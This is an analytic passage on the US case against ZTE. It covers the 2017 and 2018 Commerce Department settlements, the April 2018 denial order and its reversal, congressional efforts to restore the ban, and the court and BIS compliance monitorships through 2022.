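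OFAC's remedy was much milder than BIS's. OFAC had to give ZTE at least 30 days to answer an accusation or correct the problem, and could then cancel the settlement and reopen the old case. BIS could stop ZTE's production lines by activating the denial order, and did so in April 2018, little more than a year after suspending it.

BIS also required six annual audits of ZTE's compliance with export law. The court's monitor would carry out the first three, and ZTE would propose candidates for the other three, subject to BIS's approval. The auditor could not act as ZTE's lawyer or go to work for the company within two years of finishing the job. ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of their knowledge the company was complying.

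Several of the other terms closely matched what ZTE had done wrong. The company, which had deleted its Iranian sales data, had to keep its export records in the United States or make them fully accessible from there. It had to train managers and employees throughout the group and send BIS the training materials every quarter until 2020. It also had to warn its suppliers and contractors that US law generally prohibited sending items subject to the EAR to the five embargoed countries.

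American officials gained the right to check where ZTE's past and future shipments ended up, in China and elsewhere. But the checks had to follow an existing arrangement with China's Ministry of Commerce, so they depended partly on the Chinese government. Much of the remaining oversight depended on ZTE's honesty. The company had to report credible evidence of its own violations, though it had just admitted lying to investigators and to its own lawyers. The monitor and the auditors were supposed to catch what ZTE didn't report, and the denial order was supposed to deter it from lying.

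BIS also made payment and compliance a condition of every export licence or other permission that ZTE held or might receive. ZTE could therefore lose a licence for a breach unrelated to the licensed goods.

### The Entity List and the executives

The committee that controls the Entity List agreed to remove ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun. It found that they had met their commitments to the government on time and had otherwise cooperated, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017). This finding was generous, because ZTE was still deceiving investigators at the start of the year it described. It is more plausible for the period after ZTE confessed in April 2016, but BIS said it could not publish the detailed information behind the decision for national security reasons.

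On the day BIS removed the two companies from its Entity List, it added ZTE's former chief executive, Shi Lirong, for signing the 2011 report on isolation companies. The listing publicly identified Shi as responsible, but it was not a criminal charge and probably had little practical effect on a private individual.

The Justice Department charged only the company. The general counsel and the executive vice-presidents for sales and logistics had signed the 2011 report with Shi. The plea agreement required all four to leave ZTE within six months and ended any payments the company owed them. It did not protect them or anyone else at ZTE from prosecution.

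The plea imposed no criminal penalty on the people who had run the scheme, though Attorney General Jeff Sessions said it held ZTE accountable. Investigators had been able to serve several senior ZTE managers with subpoenas to appear before the grand jury in 2013 and 2014. Prosecuting executives who stayed in China would have been harder, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

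## The denial order of April 2018

On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the denial order it had suspended the year before. The order cut off ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun from American goods, software and technology until 13 March 2025. BIS acted because ZTE had lied about punishing employees involved in the Iranian scheme, and did not accuse the company of new sales to Iran or North Korea. Within four weeks ZTE had stopped most of its business.

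### The false statements about discipline

ZTE's outside lawyers sent the US government two letters about disciplining employees, according to the *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order* (2018) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In the first, dated 30 November 2016, while BIS was still investigating the company, ZTE described punishments that it had imposed or would soon impose, including letters of reprimand and bonus cuts. In the second, dated 20 July 2017, four months into its probation, ZTE confirmed that it had carried out the measures against nine named employees.

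US agents had wanted to interview nearly all of the nine. Some had signed an internal memo on evading US export controls or were listed in it as core project members, and some had met ZTE's chief executive to discuss further evasion. Three had been on the team that deleted the Iranian sales records in early 2016.

The two letters covered 39 employees and officials. ZTE had promised to dismiss four senior employees and to reprimand the other 35 or reduce their bonuses, according to US officials quoted in *U.S. ban on sales to China's ZTE opens fresh front* (Stecklow, Freifeld and Jiang, 2018). It dismissed the four but sent no reprimands until March 2018. It also paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the employees concerned, some of whom should have lost 30% to 50% of theirs.

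BIS also thought ZTE had inflated the number of people it claimed to have punished. Some had resigned long before the first letter, a few as early as 2012 or 2013, and ZTE had not shown that they left for disciplinary reasons. BIS did not count this among the false statements.

The deception came to light because BIS asked ZTE on 2 February 2018 for a status report on everyone identified in the letters, including their pay and bonuses since March 2017. ZTE sent the missing reprimands about a month later. On 6 March its lawyers admitted in a conference call that both letters contained false statements. BIS formally notified ZTE on 13 March that it proposed to activate the suspended penalties, and ZTE replied three days later.

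BIS based its order on ZTE's false statements, not on ZTE's failure to punish anyone. The EAR prohibit false statements to BIS during an investigation, and the 2017 settlement required ZTE to answer BIS's questions truthfully. The July 2017 letter violated both. The November 2016 letter predated the settlement, but the EAR treat a statement to BIS as continuing until the company corrects it in writing, so ZTE had been in breach from the first day of its probation.

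### ZTE's defence

ZTE did not dispute that the statements were false, but argued that deliberately deceiving the government would have been irrational. It asked why it would risk another $300 million and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending reprimands and cutting some bonuses. It wanted BIS to wait for an internal investigation to answer that question. In the meantime, it offered to deduct the money from the employees' 2017 bonuses, as far as Chinese law allowed, and to pursue some former employees for repayment.

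The argument is partly persuasive. The sums at stake for ZTE must have been tiny compared with the penalty, and negligence or resistance inside the company could explain the missing reprimands. But BIS replied that further investigation could not make the statements true, so ZTE's reasons did not matter. It also pointed out that ZTE had taken irrational risks before, when it kept breaking the law and destroyed evidence despite knowing it was under investigation. Given that history, ZTE's claim that it would never have been so foolish was a weak defence.

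ZTE (2018) was more combative in a public statement on 20 April, calling the penalty unfair and threatening legal action. It said it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017, trained over 65,000 employees and provided more than 132,000 pages of documents. It also claimed to have found the problem itself and reported it immediately. That claim was misleading at best, because ZTE admitted the problem 32 days after BIS had asked for the pay records that would have exposed the lie.

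### What the order prohibited

BIS named only ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun in the order, but it also bound their directors, employees and agents when acting for them. BIS could add affiliated companies later, after giving them notice. Leaving out ZTE's other subsidiaries probably did little to help them, because Kangxun bought the group's parts.

The order imposed the usual ban on trading in items subject to the EAR, and also stopped the two companies from using export licences they already had. The ban on repairs and updates covered even ZTE's non-American equipment if the work required an American item. ZTE therefore had trouble maintaining its existing equipment as well as building new products.

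### From the order to the shutdown

Stecklow and colleagues reported that American companies supplied an estimated 25% to 30% of the components in ZTE's equipment. Qualcomm made most of the chips in ZTE's phones. Fortune (2018) also listed the memory maker Micron as a supplier, along with Lumentum and Acacia, which make parts for fibre-optic networks.

The optical companies were especially exposed. Acacia had earned just under a third of its 2017 revenue from ZTE. It suspended the affected transactions, and its shares fell 35%. Oclaro had earned 18% of its revenue from ZTE in its 2017 financial year, and its shares fell 14%. Oclaro (2018) later confirmed that the sanctions had stopped it from shipping to ZTE between April and June.

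The ban affected all of ZTE's main products. The New York Times reported that ZTE's wireless stations ran on American microchips, its fibre networks contained American optical components, and its phones used Google's Android. Android is free, but Richard Windsor, an independent analyst, told Reuters that the ban probably covered Google's app store. An Android phone is almost impossible to sell outside China without the store.

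ZTE had few spare parts in reserve. The research firm Cignal AI found that ZTE and Huawei had stopped stockpiling optical components as insurance because the industry considered the matter closed after the 2017 settlement. ZTE had essentially run out of inventory in about a month, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral.

At ZTE's request, the stock exchanges in Hong Kong and Shenzhen halted trading in its shares on 17 April, when the company was worth about $20 billion. On 6 May ZTE announced that it had asked BIS to stay the order. Three days later, ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) said that "the major operating activities of the Company have ceased", but that the company still had sufficient cash. Trading in Hong Kong was suspended for eight weeks. ZTE applied to resume it on 13 June, after agreeing a new settlement with BIS, according to ZTE's *Inside Information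 Announcement and Resumption of Trading* (2018).

By 10 May ZTE's three main divisions had almost stopped selling, and the company had suspended sales on its website and its main online phone shop. The Australian operator Telstra had stopped offering its devices. At the Shenzhen plant, managers called workers in for training every other day or so, and the workers spent the rest of their time in nearby dormitories. But employees were still working at a Beijing research centre, Zhang and Mcmorrow (2018) reported in *China's ZTE teeters as US ban hits operations*.

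Phone companies that had built their networks with ZTE equipment also had reason to worry. MTN, which served 220 million people in 22 countries in Africa and the Middle East, was assessing contingency plans. A buyer of telecoms components told Zhang and Mcmorrow that prices of available ZTE goods had risen by 50% or more. He expected all of ZTE's equipment to become scrap if production stopped completely for a year.

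### The financial damage

The figures in ZTE's *2018 Annual Report Summary and Results Announcement* show how sharply sales fell, in billions of renminbi:

| 2018 | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Excluding one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 27.5 | −5.4 | −0.03 |
| April–June | 11.9 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| July–September | 19.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| October–December | 26.7 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| Full year | 85.5 | −7.0 | −3.4 |

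ZTE's revenue fell 57% from the first quarter of 2018 to the second, and its full-year revenue was 21% lower than in 2017. The company lost RMB 7.0 billion (about $1 billion) in 2018, after making a profit of RMB 4.6 billion in 2017.

The shutdown caused only part of that loss. ZTE attributed the loss mainly to the $1 billion penalty it paid to get the ban lifted, and to operating losses and provisions from the stoppage. It evidently charged the penalty to the first quarter, which had ended before BIS issued the order. It also wrote down its stake in the phone maker Nubia by RMB 1.1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *ZTE confirms FY loss of CNY 7 billion* (2019). The loss excluding one-off items, RMB 3.4 billion, better reflects the underlying business's performance, and compares with a profit of RMB 0.9 billion on the same basis in 2017.

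The ban did less lasting harm to Oclaro than the fall in its share price had suggested. Oclaro's revenue was $120.9 million in the quarter without ZTE and rose 9% in the next, mainly because shipments to ZTE resumed, according to Semiconductor Today's *Oclaro quarterly revenue rebounds by 9% to $131.7m* (2018).

China's market for optical network equipment was 17% smaller in the second quarter than a year earlier. Adams (2018), in *Global Optical Equipment Market Down but EMEA Up*, listed ZTE's shutdown and lower Chinese spending among the causes. Huawei's share of the world market rose to a record 36%. ZTE's absence may have helped Huawei, which American officials had also long considered a security threat.

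### Whether the order was proportionate

BIS argued that another $300 million fine was unlikely to persuade ZTE to tell the truth when paying $892 million had not. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that ZTE had lied when the government first caught it, again during its reprieve, and again on probation. Settlements that rely on companies to report their own violations cannot work if lying has no serious consequences. ZTE had also accepted the suspended order in 2017, knowing that any breach could activate it.

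Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Clinton, saw the order as the normal result of a violation. In Radio Free Asia's *China's ZTE Seeks to Ease US Export Ban*, he said that political leaders sometimes overrule enforcement officials but had not done so this time.

The case against the order is that it was too severe. Eric Hirschhorn, a former Commerce under secretary who had been heavily involved in the ZTE investigation, warned that it might put the company out of business, because many banks and companies outside the United States would also avoid dealing with ZTE. Very few of ZTE's roughly 75,000 employees had anything to do with the letters, and the phone companies that depended on its equipment had done nothing wrong.

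Government staff had recommended a smaller, financial penalty, according to MassPoint's *Government Professionals (Staff) Recommended a Lesser Monetary Penalty*. MassPoint also objected that Senator Rubio and others had justified the ban with broader concerns about China, which it considered out of place in a case about specific violations. The Commerce Department said the order had nothing to do with trade disputes. ZTE's admissions were enough to establish the breach, but BIS had discretion over the punishment, and tensions with China could have influenced its choice.

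BIS had options between a $300 million fine and a seven-year ban. The 2017 terms allowed it to activate a denial order of up to seven years, so it could have cut ZTE off for three months or a year. BIS explained at length in its order why a further fine would not reform ZTE, but gave no separate reason for imposing the maximum ban. ZTE could not last four weeks without American parts, so seven years would probably have put it out of business.

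A ban of some kind was a reasonable response to repeated lying, but seven years was excessive as a punishment for false claims about reprimands and bonuses. A defender of the order could reply that the threat had to be that severe to bring about real change. The brokerage Jefferies expected from the start that ZTE would settle within three to five months. If BIS expected the same, the seven-year term was a way to make ZTE accept stricter terms. BIS did not present it that way, however, and instead described ZTE as unable or unwilling to be a trustworthy recipient of American goods.

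### The push for Chinese chips

Some critics thought the order would harm the United States by giving China a stronger reason to make its own chips. President Xi Jinping told scientists in April that "China must rely on itself for core technologies", and officials confirmed they were raising a large new fund to invest in chips. Chris Lane, a telecoms analyst at Sanford C. Bernstein, predicted China would spend billions of dollars to prevent a repeat. He thought this might leave the United States worse off in the long run, though the effort could take China a decade.

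China was already trying to reduce its dependence on American components before the order. *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations* (Meyer, 2018) noted that the possibility of losing them had driven a large research effort in recent years. Cignal AI had rejected a similar claim about the earlier restrictions on ZTE, because Huawei and others were doing advanced optical research before 2016. The denial order probably made an existing policy more urgent and easier to defend inside China. It is much harder to show how much of China's later spending on chips resulted from the order.

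The order did not quickly make ZTE itself less dependent on American suppliers. In August 2018, after the ban had ended, ZTE's new chairman said the company was "back on track". Barrett (2018), in *Embattled ZTE Is Back on Track, But Its Core Problem Remains*, observed that this put ZTE back in the same precarious position.

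## The June 2018 settlement that lifted the ban

On 13 May 2018, a week after ZTE asked BIS to stay the denial order, President Donald Trump tweeted that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE "back into business fast" because the ban had cost too many Chinese jobs (Trump, 2018). ZTE signed a new settlement with BIS on 7 June. BIS ended the ban on 13 July, after 89 days.

### Xi's request and the trade talks

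The United States and China were negotiating over trade at the time, and Trump was threatening tariffs on up to $150 billion of Chinese goods. When an American delegation that included Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross visited Beijing on 3 and 4 May, Chinese officials objected to ZTE's punishment. They said the Americans had agreed to tell Trump about the objections, according to Euronews (2018). China's negotiators were due in Washington two days after Trump's post.

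The post surprised many of Trump's advisers. Government agencies had not discussed the change of policy beforehand, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by WBUR (2018), a Boston radio station. The Journal's sources described Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, who was also leading the trade talks, as the key figure in the discussions about ZTE.

Ross told reporters on 14 May that the ban was an enforcement action, separate from trade, and that he was looking for "alternative remedies". But a few hours later Trump wrote that the matter was "reflective of the larger trade deal we are negotiating with China" and of his personal relationship with Xi, according to a Bloomberg report carried by AJOT, a transport trade journal.

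On 17 May, Trump said that Xi had asked him to look at the case and that anything he did for ZTE would be "a small component of the overall deal", according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg*. Five days later, he told reporters he was reviewing the ban "as a favor" to Xi.

Trump also gave a commercial reason. According to the White House transcript of the 22 May remarks, he said that closing ZTE was hurting its American suppliers and that they had complained. He then described the settlement he wanted: a fine of perhaps $1.3 billion, new management, a new board, strict security rules, and a requirement that ZTE buy a large share of its parts from American companies. The eventual settlement was broadly similar, but did not require ZTE to buy anything from American suppliers.

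### The terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* replaced the bureau's March 2017 settlement with ZTE but left the company's criminal plea and its settlement with OFAC in place. ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun admitted the false statements about discipline as well as the original 380 violations.

ZTE had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and, within 90 days, put another $400 million in escrow at an American bank, where neither side could freely draw on it. BIS would lift the ban only after ZTE had done both, which ZTE did in 35 days. If ZTE breaks the terms during its ten years of probation, BIS can demand some or all of the $400 million, and the escrow agent must hand it over immediately. In 2017, by contrast, BIS had relied on ZTE's promise to pay the suspended part of its penalty.

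ZTE also had 30 days to replace the entire boards of both companies. It had to dismiss everyone at or above the rank of senior vice-president, and any other executive responsible for the original violations or the false statements, and it could not rehire them. BIS could grant exemptions. The 2017 plea had forced out only four people. Because the new rule covered everyone above a certain rank, it must also have removed some managers who had nothing to do with Iran or the letters. By 13 July ZTE had replaced its whole board and senior leadership, according to the Commerce Department (2018).

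#### The compliance coordinator

The most unusual term requires ZTE to pay for a special compliance coordinator, an outsider whom BIS selects. The coordinator checks ZTE's compliance with US export law for the full ten years, with at least six staff. ZTE must give the team access to its employees, records, systems and premises, and cannot hire any member of the team until five years after the order ends.

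The Commerce Department described the team as answerable to BIS. Under the agreement, the coordinator must report "equally" to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board, and is not an agent of either side. But BIS has much more control than ZTE. Only BIS can remove the coordinator, and its decision is final if ZTE objects to something the coordinator wants to do.

The coordinator must promptly tell both BIS and ZTE about credible evidence of an unreported violation. The terms the Justice Department negotiated in 2017 for the court's monitor would normally have let ZTE report the violation first. That monitor, James Stanton, kept his post under the new settlement, which raised the number of compliance audits from six to nine. Stanton would carry out the first three and the coordinator the other six.

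#### Checks and disclosures

For transactions after 2 March 2017, the settlement also let BIS inspect shipments in China without following its arrangement with China's Ministry of Commerce. ZTE could no longer cite the arrangement to refuse a check, though Chinese authorities could presumably still obstruct one.

ZTE had 180 days to publish, in Chinese and English, the export classification of every item it sold that was subject to the EAR, along with calculations of the US content in its products where the *de minimis* rule applied. A customer could then look up whether a particular ZTE router was subject to US rules. ZTE also had 90 days to give BIS a detailed account of the Chinese government's ownership and control of the company, and four years to hold two public conferences in China on obeying US export law.

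Like the earlier settlement, this one depended partly on ZTE's honesty, because it required the company to report its own violations and kept the exception for Chinese state secrets.

#### The new suspended denial order

BIS approved the settlement on 8 June 2018, and its order included a new suspended denial order against ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun. The suspended order lasts ten years, until 8 June 2028, so both companies were still subject to it when Reuters reported the H200 licence in July 2026.

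If ZTE breaks any of the terms before then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can activate a ban lasting ten years from the day it establishes the breach, a term repeated in its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). A breach in the last months of probation could therefore lead to a ban lasting until 2038. ZTE would get notice and a chance to respond, but it gave up its rights to appeal and to challenge the decision in court. BIS can also revoke any export licence in which ZTE has an interest, which probably includes licences held by its suppliers.

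### What the two settlements cost

| | 2017 settlement | 2018 settlement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | $892.4 million | $1,000 million | $1,892.4 million |
| Held in escrow | none | $400 million | $400 million |
| Total | $892.4 million | $1,400 million | $2,292.4 million |

ZTE has therefore paid about $1.89 billion and stands to lose another $400 million. Together these come to $2.29 billion, the total the law firm Wiley gave in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*. If ZTE completes its probation, BIS will waive the $400 million and the escrow will end.

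Adding up the two announced penalties, $1.19 billion and $1.4 billion, gives a misleading $2.59 billion. That sum includes the $300 million that BIS suspended in 2017, which ZTE never paid and no longer owes. The 2018 agreement set the whole BIS penalty, covering both settlements, at $1.761 billion:

$361 million paid in 2017 + $1 billion paid in 2018 + $400 million in escrow = $1.761 billion

The June 2018 settlement raised ZTE's BIS penalty by $1.1 billion from its 2017 level. ZTE paid $1 billion more, and the amount at risk rose from $300 million to $400 million.

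Sources disagree on whether BIS re-imposed the $300 million penalty in April. The Wisconsin Project's *Letting ZTE Off the Hook, Again?* (2018) reports that it did, along with the ban. But in a May CNBC interview quoted by MassPoint, Ross said he had to choose between taking the money and imposing the ban, and chose the ban. The 2018 agreement credits ZTE with only the $361 million, which fits Ross's account.

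The $1 billion payment alone exceeded ZTE's 2017 profit. Fortune (2018) reported in late May that ZTE estimated its losses from the ban at $3.1 billion or more. That estimate probably included a lot of lost revenue, because it was about three times the company's net loss for the whole year.

### Congress tries to restore the ban

Members of both parties objected to the reprieve before BIS had negotiated it. On 17 May the House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment that would have barred the use of a spending bill's funds to contravene the April order. MassPoint noted that the amendment would not entirely stop the administration from changing the ban.

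The more serious attempt came in the Senate, through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, proposed an amendment that would automatically restore the ban on the day the bill became law if Trump had lifted it by then.

The amendment, published by Senator Chris Van Hollen's office in *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, would have let the president ease the ban again only after certifying that ZTE had broken no US law for a year and was cooperating fully with any investigations. He would then have had to wait 30 days. ZTE did not correct its false statements until March 2018, so Trump could hardly have certified a clean year before the spring of 2019. ZTE was unlikely to survive that long without American parts.

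Ross and Mnuchin lobbied senators against the measure, but the senators replied that the deal did not address their national security concerns, according to Fortune (2018). On 13 June David Perdue, a Republican from Georgia, tried and failed to remove the ZTE provision from the bill. He argued that Congress should not restrict the administration, The Washington Times (2018) reported.

The Senate passed the defence bill on 18 June by 85 votes to 10. Senators were voting on the whole bill, which authorised $716 billion of spending, so the result is poor evidence of how many would have supported the ZTE provision alone. Good Morning America's *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE* nevertheless presented the vote as being about ZTE. The House had passed its own version without the ban, so negotiators from the two chambers had to agree on a single text.

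The White House said it "strongly objects" to the Senate provision but did not threaten a veto, according to The Hill's *White House 'strongly objects' to Senate defense bill's ZTE provision*. The White House argued that the provision upset the usual division of powers between Congress and the president, and that companies would have less reason to start obeying export law if Congress ruled out relief for them.

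BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, while the negotiators were still working. The same day, a group of senators including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, urged the negotiators to restore it. Late on 19 July, they agreed to drop the provision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018).

#### Why the attempt failed

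Marco Rubio, a Republican senator who had sponsored the amendment, said lawmakers "had to cave" on ZTE and give up the ban to get a law strengthening the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. Mnuchin and Republican lawmakers had just agreed on that law, and Rubio welcomed the agreement.

Congressional sources gave a different reason in Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018). They said the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, had found that the ban would lose the government $1.3 billion from the ZTE fine, which Congress would then have had to find elsewhere. One source accepted that the office had made this estimate but thought Democrats had used it as an excuse for not fighting very hard.

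The budget explanation is weak because ZTE had already paid the $1 billion in June and given up any right to ask for a refund. The office may have made its estimate before the payment, but the negotiators could have asked for a new one. Rubio's account is more convincing, especially since several of Foreign Policy's sources also described heavy White House lobbying. Republican leaders had little reason to risk a defence bill and an investment law for a measure that their own president opposed.

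The Senate approved the final bill by 87 votes to 10. Rubio voted against the annual defence bill for the first time in his seven years as a senator, according to the South China Morning Post's *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate bill that allows ZTE to survive*. The bill restricted the federal government from doing business with ZTE and Huawei, which limited what the two companies could sell in America but left ZTE free to buy American parts.

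### Law enforcement and the favour to Xi

The administration defended the settlement mainly by pointing to its severity. Ross said the suspended denial order, the escrow money and the compliance team would together protect national security. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," he told CNBC, as quoted in Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). He also thought the settlement would deter other companies. White House spokesman Hogan Gidley called the penalties part of a "historic enforcement action" by the Commerce Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House opposes Senate measure to reimpose ZTE sales ban*.

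Critics thought the administration had traded law enforcement for a diplomatic favour. In a letter to Trump on 15 May, 33 Senate Democrats warned that bargaining over ZTE's punishment would blur the line between export-control enforcement and trade policy. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, feared that other companies and governments would ask for similar treatment. It pointed out that Trump had withdrawn from the Iran nuclear agreement less than two weeks earlier and was threatening companies worldwide with sanctions for trading with Iran. Easing the punishment of a company that had admitted doing so would undermine that threat.

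Some critics objected to any reprieve for ZTE because they considered the company a security threat. Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, cited warnings from intelligence agencies about ZTE's phones and technology. Rubio said he had fought "to put ZTE out of business", which went well beyond punishing the company for false statements about bonuses.

The critics had good evidence that diplomacy had driven the reversal. Besides Trump's own remarks, they could cite his trade adviser, Peter Navarro. FreightWaves' *White House sending mixed messages on ZTE deal* reports that Navarro said on Fox News on 10 June that Trump had made the deal "as a personal favor to the president of China", to show goodwill for "bigger efforts". Navarro added "three strikes you're out", meaning that ZTE would get no further chances.

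John Bolton, national security adviser at the time, gave a similar account in his 2020 memoir. It describes Xi appealing personally to Trump and suggesting that he would owe Trump a favour in return, according to Zheng in the South China Morning Post. Bolton said he and other senior advisers were "aghast". He told ABC News that he could have understood easing a legal case for a clear strategic reason, but that this decision came from a conversation with Xi rather than a proper policy process, according to Good Morning America's *Bolton dismisses Trump's tough talk on China*. Bolton had fallen out with Trump by then and was promoting his book, but Trump and Navarro had said much the same in public two years earlier, although Trump still called the settlement "an amazing deal".

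The settlement was far milder than a seven-year ban, but it was much stricter than the one ZTE had broken, and stricter than the $300 million fine that Commerce Department staff had recommended in April. That makes it harder to argue that ZTE got off lightly. The settlement also met one of the Wisconsin Project's main complaints about the 2017 settlement, that too many executives from the years of the Iranian scheme were still running the company. ZTE might well have reached a settlement without Trump, since BIS had let it make a further submission about the false letters, and some analysts had expected an agreement within months.

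The greater harm was probably to the credibility of future bans. The White House reasonably argued that a company needs some prospect of relief to change its behaviour, but a company has less reason to change if its government can get that relief for it. ZTE's directors and managers lost their jobs, which would worry executives elsewhere, but Beijing also learned that appealing to the president could reopen a case Commerce officials had described as purely regulatory.

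Trump got little from China in return, at least in the trade talks. By 20 July, a week after BIS lifted the ban, the talks had broken down, the United States had imposed tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods, and Trump was threatening to tax all the rest.

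## Monitoring, probation and the bribery inquiry since 2018

Between August 2018 and March 2022, two outside monitors checked ZTE's compliance with American export law, one for the federal court in Dallas and one for BIS. The court's supervision ended when the judge let ZTE's probation expire, although he had just found the company responsible for visa fraud. BIS's supervision is due to last until 2028. The Justice Department has also been investigating whether ZTE bribed foreign officials, which could lead BIS to bring back the ban.

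### The court's monitor and the BIS coordinator

James Stanton, the Texas lawyer whom Judge Ed Kinkeade had appointed as monitor in 2017, worked for the court. On 24 August 2018, the Commerce Department named Roscoe Howard to a separate BIS post, special compliance coordinator, Li reported in the South China Morning Post. Howard, a partner at a Washington law firm and former chief federal prosecutor for the District of Columbia, was a more conventional choice than Stanton, a personal injury lawyer.

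The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) said that BIS had chosen Howard after a "rigorous search". His appointment covers ZTE Corporation, ZTE Kangxun and, according to Yicai Global, ZTE's subsidiaries and affiliates worldwide.

| | Court's monitor | BIS coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the post | James Stanton | Roscoe Howard, appointed August 2018 |
| Who chose him | Judge Kinkeade | BIS |
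| Term | March 2017 to March 2022 | Ten years |
| Reported to | The court | BIS, and ZTE's chief executive and board |
| Could inspect | Documents, premises and staff | Employees, records, systems and premises |
| Possible result of a bad report | Longer or stricter probation | A new ban and the loss of $400 million |

The coordinator's job is broader than a monitor's. Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE's Compliance Settlement* quotes the agreement as requiring him to "coordinate, monitor, assess, and report on" ZTE's compliance, so he helps organise the work he assesses. ZTE still runs its own compliance programme, however, so Compliance Week overstated his role when it described the arrangement as a compliance department appointed by the US government.

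### The extension of probation in October 2018

ZTE's probation was originally due to end in March 2020. On 3 October 2018, Kinkeade found that the company had violated its terms and extended both the probation and Stanton's appointment to 22 March 2022.

ZTE's probation violation involved the same conduct that BIS had already punished. Android Authority's *Judge penalizes ZTE for violating probation, extends probationary period* (2018) traced it to ZTE's failure to discipline 35 employees. Total Telecom pointed out that nobody was accusing ZTE of anything new. But BIS had imposed the ban and the fine, whereas the court was enforcing its own sentence of probation.

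Caixin's *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance Monitor's Term to 2022* (2018) reported that Kinkeade also widened Stanton's powers to match Howard's. Washington Examiner's *China's ZTE faces two more years of monitoring after violating probation* reported that Stanton would have access to the same documents as the coordinator. Without that change, the court's monitor could have known less about ZTE than BIS did.

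The extension brought ZTE's probation to five years, the longest that federal law allows for a felony, so Kinkeade could not extend it again if ZTE broke the terms a second time.

### The visa-fraud hearing and the end of probation

A second alleged violation came up in the last weeks of the probation. In March 2021 a court in Atlanta had unsealed an indictment of Jianjun Yu, a former ZTE research director, and Gee-Kung Chang, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Prosecutors alleged that from at least 2014 until 2018 the two men brought Chinese researchers to the United States on J-1 exchange-visitor visas. The university sponsored the visas, but the researchers allegedly went to work for ZTE.

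Prosecutors did not charge ZTE. Chang pleaded not guilty, and ZTE said that Yu had left the company in 2019. But ZTE's probation barred it from committing a federal felony, and part of the alleged scheme took place after the probation began. Kinkeade held a hearing on 14 March 2022 to decide whether ZTE had broken that condition. ZTE's shares had already fallen that month on news of the possible violation.

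The judge ruled on 22 March, the last day of the probation. *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling*, a Reuters report carried by Fox Business, says he found ZTE legally responsible for Yu's actions. China Economic Review's *ZTE probation set to end after US judge ruling* adds that he considered the conspiracy allegations true. A judge can find a breach of probation on weaker evidence than a jury needs for a conviction, so the ruling did not settle whether Yu or Chang was guilty.

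Kinkeade nevertheless imposed no further punishment. ZTE argued that the events were more than three years old, that new managers had improved its compliance, and that it had already received the maximum probation and fine. The judge wrote that there was an "open question about legal tools left for the court". He encouraged the government to pursue any reasonable charges or civil penalties against ZTE, especially over export compliance.

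Some coverage made the outcome sound more favourable to ZTE. TelecomTV's *ZTE finally exits the longest corporate probation period in US history* said the judge did not think Yu's actions serious enough to keep the company on probation. The judge's own doubts about his powers are a better explanation, since he would hardly have invited prosecutors to pursue ZTE if he had thought the matter trivial. (ZTE can at most share the record in TelecomTV's title, because any company that serves the five-year maximum has been on probation for as long.)

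The ruling closed the criminal case that had begun with the 2017 plea. Six days later Senator Marco Rubio, who had tried to restore the ban in 2018, wrote to the Commerce and Justice departments, citing the visa case as further evidence of ZTE's "malign actions and noncompliance" (Rubio, 2022).

### The public evidence on ZTE's compliance

Torres Trade Law's *ZTE's Court-Appointed Monitorship Comes to a Close* called the arrangement the largest criminal monitorship in US history. Few records of it are public. The court sealed nearly all the hearings and filings in the case without explanation, according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *United States v. ZTE Corporation*. Stanton's reports to the court were confidential, and BIS has not generally published Howard's.

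In June 2022, Reuters and Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, asked the court to unseal the records. They argued that the public had a right to see them under common law and the First Amendment. One of their reasons was the reported personal relationship between the monitor and the judge.

DP Tribune gives that relationship much more weight, saying that Stanton and Kinkeade both attended Baylor University and are said to be close friends. It quotes Stanton in 2018 as saying the judge "made me the Christian, father, and lawyer I am today". The article is an opinion piece that favours ZTE, so its conclusion that the appointment was improper should be treated with some caution. But the news organisations, which had no reason to favour ZTE, raised the same concern. If the records were open, outsiders could check whether Stanton had been too lenient or too harsh, or had lacked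 the expertise for the job.

Most of what is known about the monitor's findings comes from the March 2022 hearing and ruling. Evans Rice, a lawyer for ZTE, told the court that in 2020 the monitor had recognised "a sea change" in the company's commitment to compliance. Rice was paid to defend ZTE and was quoting a few words from a document that the public could not read, but misrepresenting the monitor's reports would have been risky because the judge had received them.

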